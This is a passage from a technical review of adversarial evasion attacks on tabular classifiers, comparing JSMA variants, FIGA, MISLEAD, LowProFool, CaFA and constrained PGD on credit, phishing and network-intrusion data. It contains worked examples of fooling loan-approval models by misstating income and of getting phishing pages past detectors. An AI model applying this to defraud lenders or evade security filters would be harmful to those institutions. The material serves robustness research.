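He et al. drew on image benchmarks to choose attacks that work on tables and have full access to the model. JSMA meets both conditions, but they don't explain why they left it out. Another large benchmark, *TabularBench*, tests more than 200 models in five areas of finance, healthcare and security. But it uses a single ensemble of gradient and search attacks to compare models and defences, so it can't rank JSMA against FGSM or PGD.

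DeepFool is no substitute for JSMA, because it changes every feature and aims for a small L2 distance. Its results confirm that spreading a change evenly across features makes the L2 distance larger than necessary on many kinds of tables. They don't show how few features an attacker could change and still succeed, or whether JSMA's concentrated changes are smaller than DeepFool's in L1. *TabAttackBench* reports neither L1 nor L∞ distances. For JSMA, the best evidence on tables is still the handful of intrusion detection experiments and the recombined attacks of Sheatsley and colleagues. Apart from the image data, these all use computer security data.

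Part of the gap would be easy to close, because He and colleagues have published their trained models, including the eleven logistic regressions. The regressions' weights are enough to calculate the waste ratio of an even change under L2 and its counterpart under L1. These ratios would show on which of the eleven tables JSMA has the most to gain, without running any attacks.

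## Attacks that weight features by importance

Several attacks use a feature's importance score to decide how far to move it, but researchers have used these scores in opposite ways. Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, put the whole change into the most important features, because these move the prediction furthest. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, prefer the least important ones, because a loan officer is less likely to check them. Gressel and colleagues disagree with that advice, but they want a strong effect from a limited change, while Ballet and colleagues want a change that nobody notices, even if it is larger.

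### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

JSMA already favours important features, but its original saliency map gives equal weight to every class other than the target. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* shows why this can lead to poor feature choices. Suppose a model grades a loan A, B, C or D with probabilities 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, and the attacker wants a B. Lowering the logit for D does not help, because D's probability is already 0.

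Suppose also that increasing either of two features raises B's logit at a rate of 1. Increasing the first also lowers A's logit at a rate of 0.2 and D's at a rate of 2, while increasing the second lowers only A's, at a rate of 1. JSMA scores the features 2.2 and 1 and picks the first. Weighted JSMA multiplies each derivative for a non-target class by that class's probability. The scores become 0.1 and 0.5, so it picks the second feature, which raises B's probability faster.

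Taylor JSMA keeps these weights and also multiplies each derivative by the distance between the feature's current value and its maximum. Without this factor, JSMA greedily chooses a feature with weight 2 that can rise by only 0.1 over one with weight 1 that can rise by 0.5. Taylor JSMA chooses the second because its product is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the first.

The researchers ran all three versions on test images, raising each chosen value to its maximum. They report the success rate and the average number of values changed in successful attacks.

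| Images | JSMA | Weighted JSMA | Taylor JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87.3%, 44.6 | 97.0%, 38.1 | 98.7%, 35.5 |
| Small colour photographs | 84.9%, 46.1 | 95.0%, 38.8 | 97.0%, 37.5 |

Taylor JSMA changed about a fifth fewer values than JSMA. The real advantage is probably larger, because Taylor JSMA's average includes images on which JSMA failed. Taylor JSMA still changed far more values than necessary. On 100 of the colour photographs, a version of Carlini–Wagner designed for L0 changed only 25 values on average and succeeded in 99.9% of attempts. But it took about an hour and a half to attack one photograph for all nine wrong classes, compared with 100 seconds for the JSMA variants.

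The probability weights help only when there are more than two classes, and these datasets have ten. A two-class model has only one wrong class, so its probability multiplies every feature's score by the same number and the ranking stays the same. Weighted JSMA is therefore identical to the original on a model that predicts repayment or default, though it could help on LendingClub's seven grades. Taylor JSMA can still differ from the original on two classes, but its extra factor is based on moving a chosen feature all the way to its maximum. With a small θ, it can pass over a salient feature that has plenty of room for the next step.

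The experimenters also compared a non-targeted Taylor JSMA with FGSM. On the digits, Taylor JSMA's changes had an average L1 size of 13.6 and an average L2 length of 3.5, compared with 227 and 12.8 for FGSM. On the colour photographs, Taylor JSMA's L1 size was again far smaller, but FGSM's L2 length was slightly shorter, at 2.74 compared with 2.93, although the paper's text states that Taylor JSMA had the better L2. Taylor JSMA succeeded on every image, while FGSM succeeded on 93% of the digits and 88% of the photographs. The experimenters chose FGSM's ε for its success rate, not to find the smallest sufficient change, so these figures do not give either attack's minimum.

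### Confining PGD to the salient part of an image

A more direct test is to take one attack and change only where it may act. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, did this with PGD on photographs. CAMERAS is a method for mapping how much each pixel contributes to a network's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Ψ for this map, their version of PGD minimises

J(x + δ, t) + β‖δ ⊙ (1 − Ψ)‖₂

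where J is the loss for the class t that the attacker wants, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and β is 50. Changing a pixel costs nothing where Ψ is 1 and costs most where Ψ is 0, so the change collects in the salient regions without being strictly limited to them.

Jalwana and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet's validation images. For each image, they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Using a saliency map with PGD cut the norm of its perturbation by 56.5% on average, while the network's confidence in the wrong class stayed at 99.99%. Because PGD was equally effective with and without the map, this is good evidence that a change aimed at salient inputs can be smaller.

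However, some of the reduction may come from the added term's penalty on size rather than from the map, since ordinary PGD does not favour changes smaller than the budget. A run with the same penalty spread evenly over the image would have separated the two effects. The 56.5% figure also comes from images, where the salient region contains thousands of neighbouring pixels, so it does not carry over to a table with a few dozen columns.

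### Ranking features without a gradient

The Feature Importance Guided Attack (FIGA) needs no gradient and works on any kind of model, including tree ensembles. The attacker needs to know the features and their average values in each class. Gressel and colleagues tested it mainly on detectors of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

FIGA first ranks the features over a whole dataset, for example by information gain, which measures how well a feature separates the classes. It then moves the top n features towards their averages in the target class. If legitimate web addresses are longer than phishing addresses on average, FIGA lengthens the phishing address. (The published pseudocode subtracts the two averages in the wrong order, which would shorten it, but the text describes the direction correctly.)

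Unlike FGSM's ε, FIGA's ε sets the total change. If S is the sum of a record's features after min-max scaling, each chosen feature moves by εS/n. Until a feature reaches the end of its range, the sizes are

L1 = εS, L2 = εS/√n, L∞ = εS/n

When FIGA spreads the same ε over more features, the L1 size of the perturbation stays the same but its L2 and L∞ sizes shrink. For a record with S = 10, an ε of 0.246 spread over six features moves each by 0.41, for an L2 length of 1.00. Spread over 52 features, it moves each by 0.05, for an L2 length of 0.34, about a third as large.

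On the main phishing dataset, which has 52 features, FIGA got every phishing page past a logistic regression by changing 6 features with ε = 0.246, and past a small neural network by changing 7 with ε = 0.57. Against three tree models, it needed 20 to 25 features and an ε of 4, the largest value tested, and still failed on up to 4% of the pages. Gressel and colleagues chose these settings by searching for the highest success rate against each model, so they are not the smallest changes that would have worked.

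Changing one feature was enough for every page to evade the logistic regression and the neural networks. No feature can change by more than its range, so the L1, L2 and L∞ sizes of these changes were all at most 1. As with the Max Salience Attack on loan grades, changing the same single feature in every input had a large effect, which suggests that these models' salience was highly concentrated.

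Gressel and colleagues also conclude that the choice of ranking matters much less than n and ε. Their evidence is weak, because they plot only the best success rate that each ranking achieved over all values of n and ε. At n = 52, every ranking selects all the features, so the choice of ranking has no effect. A fair test would compare the rankings at small n and the same ε.

### How a global ranking picks the wrong feature

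JSMA computes saliency separately for each record, whereas FIGA uses one ranking for the whole dataset. Averaging over a dataset can hide the feature that matters for a particular record.

Suppose a lender has refused 90 employees and 10 self-employed applicants, and each needs a model score 0.3 higher to be approved. The model relies on the debt ratio for employees and on savings for the self-employed. The table shows how much the score rises if an applicant improves either figure by one standard deviation.

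| Applicants | Debt ratio | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 90 employees | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 self-employed | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

The global ranking puts the debt ratio first. This is right for employees, who need to lower it by 0.3 standard deviations. A self-employed applicant who follows the same ranking needs to lower it by 3 standard deviations, although 0.3 standard deviations of extra savings would have been enough. In the LendingClub data, 3 standard deviations of the debt ratio is 54 percentage points, which is larger than most applicants' entire debt ratio.

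The average change is 0.57 under the global ranking and 0.30 under the local one. Yet both rankings need a change of 0.3 to fool the classifier on half of the records, and the global ranking needs ten times as much only at success rates above 90%. A comparison at a single success rate can therefore miss this difference.

A feature's correlation with the label is a third quantity, and it does not depend on the model. Suppose a table lists both monthly and annual income. Both correlate equally with repayment, but a model may put all its weight on the annual figure. The monthly figure then has no salience, and changing it does not affect the model's output. An attack that ranks features by correlation could still choose it, and so could FIGA when it ranks features by information gain, which is also calculated from the data alone.

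### Directions from SHAP values

Few tests compare importance-guided attacks with FGSM or PGD on tabular data. Gressel and colleagues ran neither FGSM nor PGD. The benchmark by He and colleagues leaves out FIGA and LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, although their paper describes both. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who counted 61 attacks on tabular models, see a need for more unified benchmarks.

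*MISLEAD* (Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) does make such a comparison. Its attack uses SHAP values, which apply a rule from game theory to divide a model's output for one record among the record's features. A positive value means that the feature's current value pushed the output up. Calculating SHAP values requires only the model's predictions, so the attack also works on decision trees and XGBoost without a substitute model.

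MISLEAD pools local SHAP values across records. It sorts each feature's values into low, medium and high bands, and records whether the SHAP values in each band are mostly positive or negative for each class. From this it builds a table of directions, such as "raise this feature to get from class 1 to class 2", which it applies to every record. It then runs a binary search for the smallest ε that works, normally between 0 and 0.5 of a feature's range. Like FIGA's ranking, the shared table can be wrong for a minority of records.

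The comparison uses a support vector machine trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. The next table gives the success rates when any wrong class counted as a success. FGM is the fast gradient method, the family of one-step attacks that includes FGSM.

| Budget ε | FGM | PGD | MISLEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 52% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 68% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 79% | 100% |

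These comparisons are at equal ε, but interpolating between the budgets allows a rough comparison at equal success. FGM needed an ε of 0.4 to succeed on 78% of the flowers, and MISLEAD needed about 0.28. That would be a 30% smaller change if ε measured change the same way for all three attacks, but Khazanchi and colleagues do not name the norm. MISLEAD's ε limits each feature separately, whereas the libraries they used for FGM and PGD also offer L2 versions, which would limit each change to half of ε if all four features changed equally. MISLEAD's search also keeps any success it finds below the limit, while FGM and PGD may have had only one attempt at each budget.

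The ranking was less clear when the attacker wanted a particular class. For one of the three species, FGM succeeded on 58% of attempts at ε = 0.2 and MISLEAD on 35%, but at ε = 0.3 MISLEAD succeeded on 86% and FGM on 60%. PGD succeeded on only 22% and 33%, well below FGM, which suggests that its settings were poor. The samples were also very small. MISLEAD's success rates for another species (31%, 62% and 94% at ε from 0.3 to 0.5) are consistent with 5, 10 and 15 flowers out of 16.

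Khazanchi and colleagues also attacked models trained on 20 features of a bank's marketing records, but did not compare MISLEAD with FGM or PGD there. At ε = 0.2, MISLEAD succeeded on 99% of records against a logistic regression and 86% against XGBoost. FGSM's step is already optimal against a logistic regression under L∞, so MISLEAD could not have beaten it on that model, and its natural advantage is on the tree models.

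*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) reports a more recent test, on images, in which an attack concentrating on pixels with large SHAP values caused a misclassification rate of 73%, against 52% for FGSM. The attacks ran at ε = 50 and ε = 0.2 respectively, values the experimenters chose to make the changes barely noticeable. These ε values are on different scales, so the attacks are not matched in size, and their success rates also differ.

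### LowProFool: moving the features nobody checks

Ballet and colleagues start with the example of a loan applicant who lies to a bank. An expert will check income closely and barely look at the number of pets. If the model gives some weight to pets, the applicant can exploit that by lying about them, even if the lie has to be much larger than one about income.

Their attack, LowProFool, gives each feature an importance vᵢ that stands for how closely an expert would check it. They use the absolute correlation between the feature and the label, and rescale these values so that the whole vector has length 1. The attack then minimises

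L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂

where t is the class the attacker wants and λ sets how strongly the attack avoids important features. It takes repeated gradient steps, clips each feature to its range, and keeps the successful record with the smallest weighted change.

We can work out what this objective favours on a linear classifier. The attacker wants the smallest ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂ that raises the score by the margin m. Writing uᵢ = vᵢδᵢ turns the weighted length into the ordinary length of u and each weight wᵢ into wᵢ/vᵢ. The usual L2 formula then applies, and converting back gives

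δᵢ = m × (wᵢ/vᵢ²) / Σⱼ(wⱼ²/vⱼ²)

The weighted problem is the same one DeepFool solves, but with the features measured in different units. The formula works for any positive weights v, including weights based on how hard each feature's value is to forge.

The invented loan model has weights of 0.5 on income, −0.8 on the debt ratio, −0.3 on credit utilisation and −0.1 on the loan amount, and a margin of 0.405. Suppose an expert's attention to these features is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

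| Smallest change under | Income | Debt ratio | Credit utilisation | Loan amount | L2 | Weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | +0.20 | −0.33 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Weighted L2 | +0.06 | −0.39 | −0.15 | −0.19 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| L∞ (FGSM) | +0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Weighting by attention reduces the misstatement of income from about $12,600 to $3,750, but the applicant has to request about $1,630 less instead of $340 less. The total change is 14% larger in L2 but 18% smaller in weighted L2.

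The attack needs a larger change when the features the expert considers important are also the ones the model weights most heavily. If v is proportional to the model's weights, each feature contributes equally to the change in score, so the features with the smallest weights must change most. With a margin of 2 and weights of (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5), the changes are (0.125, 0.5, 1, 1). Their L2 length is 1.51, more than three times the minimum. Ballet and colleagues accordingly describe their aim as exploiting discrepancies between the importance of features to the model and to the expert.

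LowProFool, DeepFool and FGSM were tested on neural networks for four credit datasets, using 250 test records from each, after the unordered categorical features were dropped. Each table cell gives the attack's success rate, the average L2 length of its changes, and their average length weighted by feature importance.

| Data | LowProFool | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94%, 0.344, 0.039 | 100%, 0.210, 0.076 | 19%, 19.69, 5.683 |
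| Default of credit cards | 86%, 0.061, 0.002 | 99.6%, 0.023, 0.005 | 59%, 1.122, 0.245 |
| Australian credit | 97%, 0.710, 0.210 | 100%, 0.500, 0.263 | 0% |
| LendingClub | 94%, 0.124, 0.014 | 99.6%, 0.107, 0.024 | 0% |

LowProFool's changes were 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's in L2, averaged over the four datasets, but between 20% and 60% smaller in weighted length. Each attack made smaller changes by the measure it minimises, as the linear calculation predicts. The averages cover only successful attacks, which slightly favours LowProFool because it failed on more records. DeepFool's advantage in L2 is therefore more certain than LowProFool's advantage in weighted length.

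FGSM's changes were at least ten times as large as those of the other two attacks, but spreading the change evenly across features cannot explain the whole difference. On the German data, FGSM's changes were 94 times as long as DeepFool's. On a linear model with 25 features, an even change can be at most five times as long as the shortest one. The standard deviation of FGSM's lengths on the German data was 75.6, nearly four times their average, so a few very large changes probably dominate the figure. FGSM's complete failure on the LendingClub data is also odd, because other researchers have used it successfully against LendingClub models. Unsuitable settings or a vanishing gradient seem likelier explanations than a general weakness on tabular data. Ballet and colleagues also did not report L∞, the measure on which FGSM should do best.

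A small weighted change may still be noticeable. On the Australian data, LowProFool's average weighted change was about four times the weighted distance from a record to its nearest neighbour. No loan officers took part in the study, so we don't know whether they tend to check the features that correlate most with the label.

### Both uses in one attack

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, use importance in both ways at once. Their attack sees only the class that the model predicts. It picks features with a probability proportional to the size of their SHAP values, changes them until the prediction flips, and then moves them back towards their original values as far as it can. But it measures the size of a change by

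d² = Σ |SHAPᵢ| × δᵢ²

so the features that it is most likely to change are also the most expensive ones to change.

Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% on models ranging from logistic regression to large language models. Success rates do not measure the size of the changes, and a distance weighted by SHAP values is not directly comparable with an L∞ or L2 budget.

On a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times its distance from its average. The weights then cancel, and the smallest change under d moves each feature by an amount inversely proportional to that distance. If all the features are equally far from their averages, this change moves every feature by the same amount, as in FGSM.

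SHAP values also differ from salience in a way that affects which features the attack chooses. If an applicant's debt ratio is exactly average, its SHAP value in such a model is zero, however large its weight. The attack would never pick the debt ratio, even if it were the most salient feature and changing it added nothing to d.

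## Experiments that add feature constraints and costs

The smallest perturbation that fools a model may describe a record that cannot exist, or it may cost the attacker more than a larger one would. The norms do not reveal either problem. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, distinguish four kinds of limit on what an attacker can change:

- Some features are fixed. In their version of the LendingClub data, the attacker cannot alter the 19 features that the lender controls.
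- Every feature has a lowest and a highest possible value.
- Features have types. An applicant can have three or four credit cards but not 3.3, and exactly one column in a one-hot group must hold a 1.
- Some features depend on others. A monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term, so an attacker who changes only the instalment creates an impossible record.

### When the most salient feature is out of reach

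In the invented loan model, the debt ratio has the largest weight, and lowering it by 0.51 standard deviations is enough for approval. But suppose the lender gets this ratio from a credit bureau, so the applicant cannot alter it. The applicant can still overstate income, pay down card balances for a few weeks to reduce credit utilisation, or ask for a smaller loan. Suppose a change of one standard deviation costs the applicant $800 for income, $300 for credit utilisation and $500 for the loan amount.

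| Single change that would win approval | Standard deviations | Ordinary units | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the debt ratio | 0.51 | 9.1 points | Impossible |
| Raise income | 0.81 | $50,000 | $648 |
| Lower credit utilisation | 1.35 | 33 points | $405 |
| Lower the loan amount | 4.05 | $33,900 | Impossible |

The last change is impossible because the applicant is asking for only $12,000. Lowering credit utilisation is the cheapest option, although it is a larger change than raising income and 2.7 times as large as the change in the debt ratio. Combining the options would not reduce the cost, because a dollar spent on utilisation raises the score by 0.001, compared with about 0.0006 for income and 0.0002 for the loan amount. LowProFool's importance weights could represent these prices.

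A link between features can also help the attacker. If the lender calculates the debt ratio from the stated income, overstating income also lowers the ratio. Overstating income by $24,400 then lowers the ratio from 16.9% to 12.2%, and the two changes together are enough for approval. This overstatement is half as large as before and costs about $317, which makes it the cheapest option.

### Do the rules protect the model?

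In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) studied how much a model is protected by constraints, the rules that real records obey. They learned the rules from data with Leslie Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. For network traffic, the surviving rules imply, for example, that a rejected connection carried no data. Sheatsley and colleagues used the most permissive form of rule to give the attacker the most freedom. They learned 5,330 rules for the NSL-KDD intrusion data, reduced to 11 features, and 1,995 for a table of phishing pages with ten features.

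When an altered record broke a rule, a solver tried to repair it by changing up to a fifth of its features. If the solver found no valid version, the attack failed. Up to 82% of the records PGD altered broke at least one rule, and enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the phishing model's accuracy.

Sheatsley and colleagues suspected that the records PGD produced were hard to repair because PGD changes so many features. They therefore designed the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which, like single-feature JSMA, changes the feature with the highest saliency score at each step. The sign of the score sets the direction, so CSP can increase one feature and decrease another. For the loan applicant, it would lower the debt ratio at every step, or raise income if the debt ratio could not be changed.

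### CaFA: adapting PGD to tables

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) later found that similar rules gave much less protection against a better attack. On the phishing data, their attack produced valid, misclassified records in 87.6% of cases, compared with the 60% that Sheatsley and colleagues reported for both PGD and CSP. Even ordinary PGD reached 67.1% after tuning.

CaFA works in three stages. The first is TabPGD, which treats each type of feature differently:

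1. It moves each numerical feature by a fixed share of that feature's range, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
2. It rounds integer features to whole numbers.
3. For a categorical feature, it adds up each category's gradient over all steps so far and selects the category with the highest total, so the record always has exactly one category.
4. It stops as soon as the prediction changes.

For continuous features, this attack is the same as sign-PGD on min-max-scaled data with early stopping. Ben-Tov and colleagues limited the change in each numerical feature to one thirtieth of its range, so an age between 17 and 90 can change by at most two years, and an integer feature with a range of less than 30 cannot change at all. The limit does not apply to categorical features.

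The second stage reduces the number of changed features. It runs TabPGD, multiplies each feature's change by its gradient, freezes the feature that contributed least, and repeats for up to 30 rounds. JSMA instead starts with an unaltered record and adds features to the set it changes.

The third stage adjusts the record to satisfy rules that database software found in the training data. Each rule, called a denial constraint, lists conditions that cannot all be true at once, such as a web address containing more digits than characters. A solver lets as few features as possible change, starting with the least constrained, and looks for values that satisfy all the rules. These new values can undo the misclassification.

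Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with ordinary PGD followed by the same projection and with two earlier attacks, C-PGD and MoEvA2. C-PGD subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that searches for small, valid changes without using gradients. For ordinary neural networks, the table gives the share of records that were both valid and misclassified, followed, where reported, by the average number of features changed and the largest change to a numerical feature as a share of its range.

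| Data | CaFA | MoEvA2 | C-PGD | PGD with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (10 features) | 58.5%, 3.1, 0.020 | 43.5%, 2.0, 0.20 | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Bank marketing (11 features) | 27.3%, 4.1, 0.012 | 8.8%, 2.8, 0.07 | 10.9% | 14.1%, 7.9, 0.16 |
| Adult (13 features) | 32.4%, 3.2, 0.011 | 20.5%, 6.0, 0.09 | 25.4% | 8.5%, 9.7, 0.01 |

CaFA succeeded most often on all three datasets. Its largest numerical changes were about six to ten times smaller than MoEvA2's, but it changed more features than MoEvA2 on two of the datasets. (The paper's text gives CaFA's changes as 15–30% of features, but these averages come to 25–37%.) The L∞ figures omit changes to categories. On the phishing data, CaFA changed about two features before projection, with an average L∞ of only 0.0005, so it must have changed mostly categories.

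The comparison puts PGD and C-PGD at a disadvantage, because they ran with a limit of 100 and steps of 1. If these settings are in the features' own units, a single step takes a proportion from 0% to 100%. The success rates also appear to include records that the model got wrong before the attack. On the bank data, these make up 11% of all records, which is higher than MoEvA2's success rate.

The rules also protect a model better when they catch more false records. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by breaking known rules of the bank data, such as the rule that a client the bank has never contacted has no previous campaign result. Valiant's rules caught 7.9% of these violations and the denial constraints caught 75.1%. When they replaced a weak set of denial constraints with a strong one, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to 30%. Strict rules therefore make a model harder to fool, but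 they also reject 12% of the genuine bank records.

### CAPGD and the Constrained Adaptive Attack

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues introduced CAPGD, designed to improve on C-PGD (written CPGD in their paper). It keeps the penalties for broken rules and adds momentum, a second run from a random start, and a step size that halves when progress stalls. It also repairs the record after every step by recalculating any feature that a formula determines from the others.

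They attacked only correctly classified records from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as loans that borrowers failed to repay. They limited each change to an L2 length of 0.5 and counted an invalid record as a failed attack. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then tries MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD fails. The table shows the accuracy of several neural networks designed for tabular data after the attacks. LCLD is their LendingClub dataset, and CTU contains network traffic from hijacked computers.

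| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| CTU, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

CPGD may have failed completely on LCLD more because of its step sizes than because of the rules. In the published formula, its ten iterations multiply the gradient by ε/10, then ε/100 and so on, and these factors add up to only ε/9. Unless the gradient's length is much greater than 1, CPGD can use only a small part of its budget, like the PGD runs of Rajhans and Khawarey. However, CAPGD still lowered RLN's accuracy to 1.1% without its adaptive steps and to 5.3% without the repairs, so no single addition explains the whole improvement. The repairs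 mattered more for TabNet, whose accuracy was 30.4% without them and 6.3% with them.

On CTU, which has 756 features and 360 rules, the gradient attacks had no effect on any of the five models tested. MoEvA2, however, found valid changes within the same budget that fooled TabNet on every record. Doubling its search to 200 iterations brought RLN and VIME below 40% accuracy, and 1,000 iterations brought both to zero, while increasing ε had little effect. A gradient attack's failure on constrained data is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

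Simonetto and colleagues also varied CAA's budget, which gives a rough idea of the change the attack needs. On another phishing dataset, fooling STG on half of the pages it had classified correctly takes an L2 change of about 0.64, by linear interpolation, while fooling TabTransformer on half takes less than 0.25. A larger budget did not always help the attack. STG's accuracy under attack on LCLD was 38.5% at ε = 1 and 48.9% at ε = 5.

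Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the same attacks on two pre-trained models for tables, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. They left out the CTU dataset because it has too many features for these models, and the CaFA attack because its rule-finding software cannot handle so many constraints.

| Data and model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
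| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| LCLD, TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| Phishing, TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Phishing, TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| Intensive care, TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| Intensive care, TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

On the phishing data, MoEvA2 found successful small changes against TabICL for most of the pages where CAPGD had failed, so CAPGD alone would make TabICL look more resistant than it is. Changes computed on another model can also work better than a direct attack, as Scholten found for TabPFN. When Djilani and colleagues computed them on RLN, TabICL's accuracy on the phishing data fell to 17.5%.

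These results do not show whether CAPGD changes features evenly or in proportion to the gradient. Simonetto and two colleagues write its step with the gradient itself, but Djilani and colleagues, including all three of them, write it with the gradient's sign.

### Staying close to real records

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* tries to keep records plausible without a list of rules or a limit on the change to each feature. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilds it from them. The attack searches for a small change to these numbers that makes the classifier mislabel the rebuilt record. Because the autoencoder was trained on real records, the records it rebuilds tend to preserve the usual relationships between features.

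The experimenters counted a record as an outlier if its compressed version was unusually far from the compressed versions of the training data. The table shows results for an ordinary neural network, with FGSM at ε = 0.5.

| Data | FGSM: misclassified | FGSM: misclassified and not an outlier | Autoencoder attack: misclassified | Autoencoder attack: misclassified and not an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
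| Adult | 95.8% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 94.6% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 80.6% |
| Handwritten digits (pen positions) | 77.0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| German credit | 98.7% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The autoencoder attack fails on the German data because 1,000 records are too few to train the autoencoder, which reconstructs only 74% of the categories correctly even without an attack. The outlier test favours this attack because it measures distance in the same compressed space where the attack keeps its changes small. FGSM might have produced fewer outliers at a smaller ε.

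The attack can stay close to real records and still change many features. On the Adult dataset, it changed 4.7 of 12 features on average, and a penalty on the number of changes kept the average between 4.6 and 4.9. A penalty on the L1 size of the changes lowered the average to 4.4 at best, while the success rate fell from 51% to as low as 29%.

### Are few changes easier to make valid than many?

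The more features an attack changes, the more likely it is to break a constraint. If each change had an independent 10% chance of breaking one, a record with two changes would be valid 81% of the time and a record with 40 changes only 1.5% of the time. This favours JSMA, which changes fewer features, over FGSM. But when one feature is calculated from another, changing either one alone always produces an invalid record, so the attacker has to change both consistently.

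Ben-Tov and colleagues ran TabPGD with and without the stage that reduces the number of changed features. This comparison separates the effect of changing fewer features from most other differences between attacks.

| Data | Valid before projection: TabPGD alone | Valid before projection: fewer features | Valid and misclassified after projection: TabPGD alone | Valid and misclassified after projection: fewer features |
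|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 19.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Bank marketing | 10.2% | 16.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Adult | 16.7% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 32.4% |

Before projection, the records with fewer changes were more often valid on all three datasets. After projection, that advantage was gone, and TabPGD alone did clearly better on the phishing data. The solver still made more of the records with fewer changes valid, but fewer of them stayed misclassified, probably because the second stage removes every change the attack doesn't need, so a small repair can push the record back across the decision boundary.

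The test on real phishing pages also supports changing few features. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 pages and tried to make the changes each attack proposed. They got up to about 55% of the pages past the detector. For one page, they only had to lengthen the web address by one character, remove one digit from it and add an unused email function to the code. Projecting onto the mined rules worked no better than changing few features, partly because the rules missed subtle links between the page's features. With only 11 pages, each page accounts for about nine percentage points of the success rate.

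In the experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues, at most 10% of CSP's records were invalid after ten iterations, compared with nearly 60% of PGD's. The solver could repair almost all of CSP's invalid records but only about 60% of PGD's on the phishing data. However, the two attacks' changes differed in total size. Ten CSP steps of 0.01 move the numerical features by at most 0.1 combined, whereas ten PGD steps can move each one by 0.1. The solver could also change only two features per record, which favors an attack that has changed few features. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack produces more valid records at the same rate of misclassification.

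In *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) credit JSMA, but not FGSM, with partly respecting the structure of the data, because JSMA leaves most features unchanged. But when they examined two randomly chosen network records that JSMA had altered, both were impossible. One connection went to ports 80 and 88 at once, and its flags contradicted the purpose of the network attack, which was to keep connections open. The other used TCP and ICMP at the same time.

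These errors occur because of how JSMA treats one-hot columns. To switch from port 80 to port 88, an attacker must lower one column and raise another, but ordinary JSMA moves both features of a pair in the same direction. Its increasing version therefore leaves port 80 set when it adds port 88. CSP and TabPGD avoid this by treating the columns as one categorical feature, and the same fix would work for JSMA. FGSM makes similar errors, usually in more columns.
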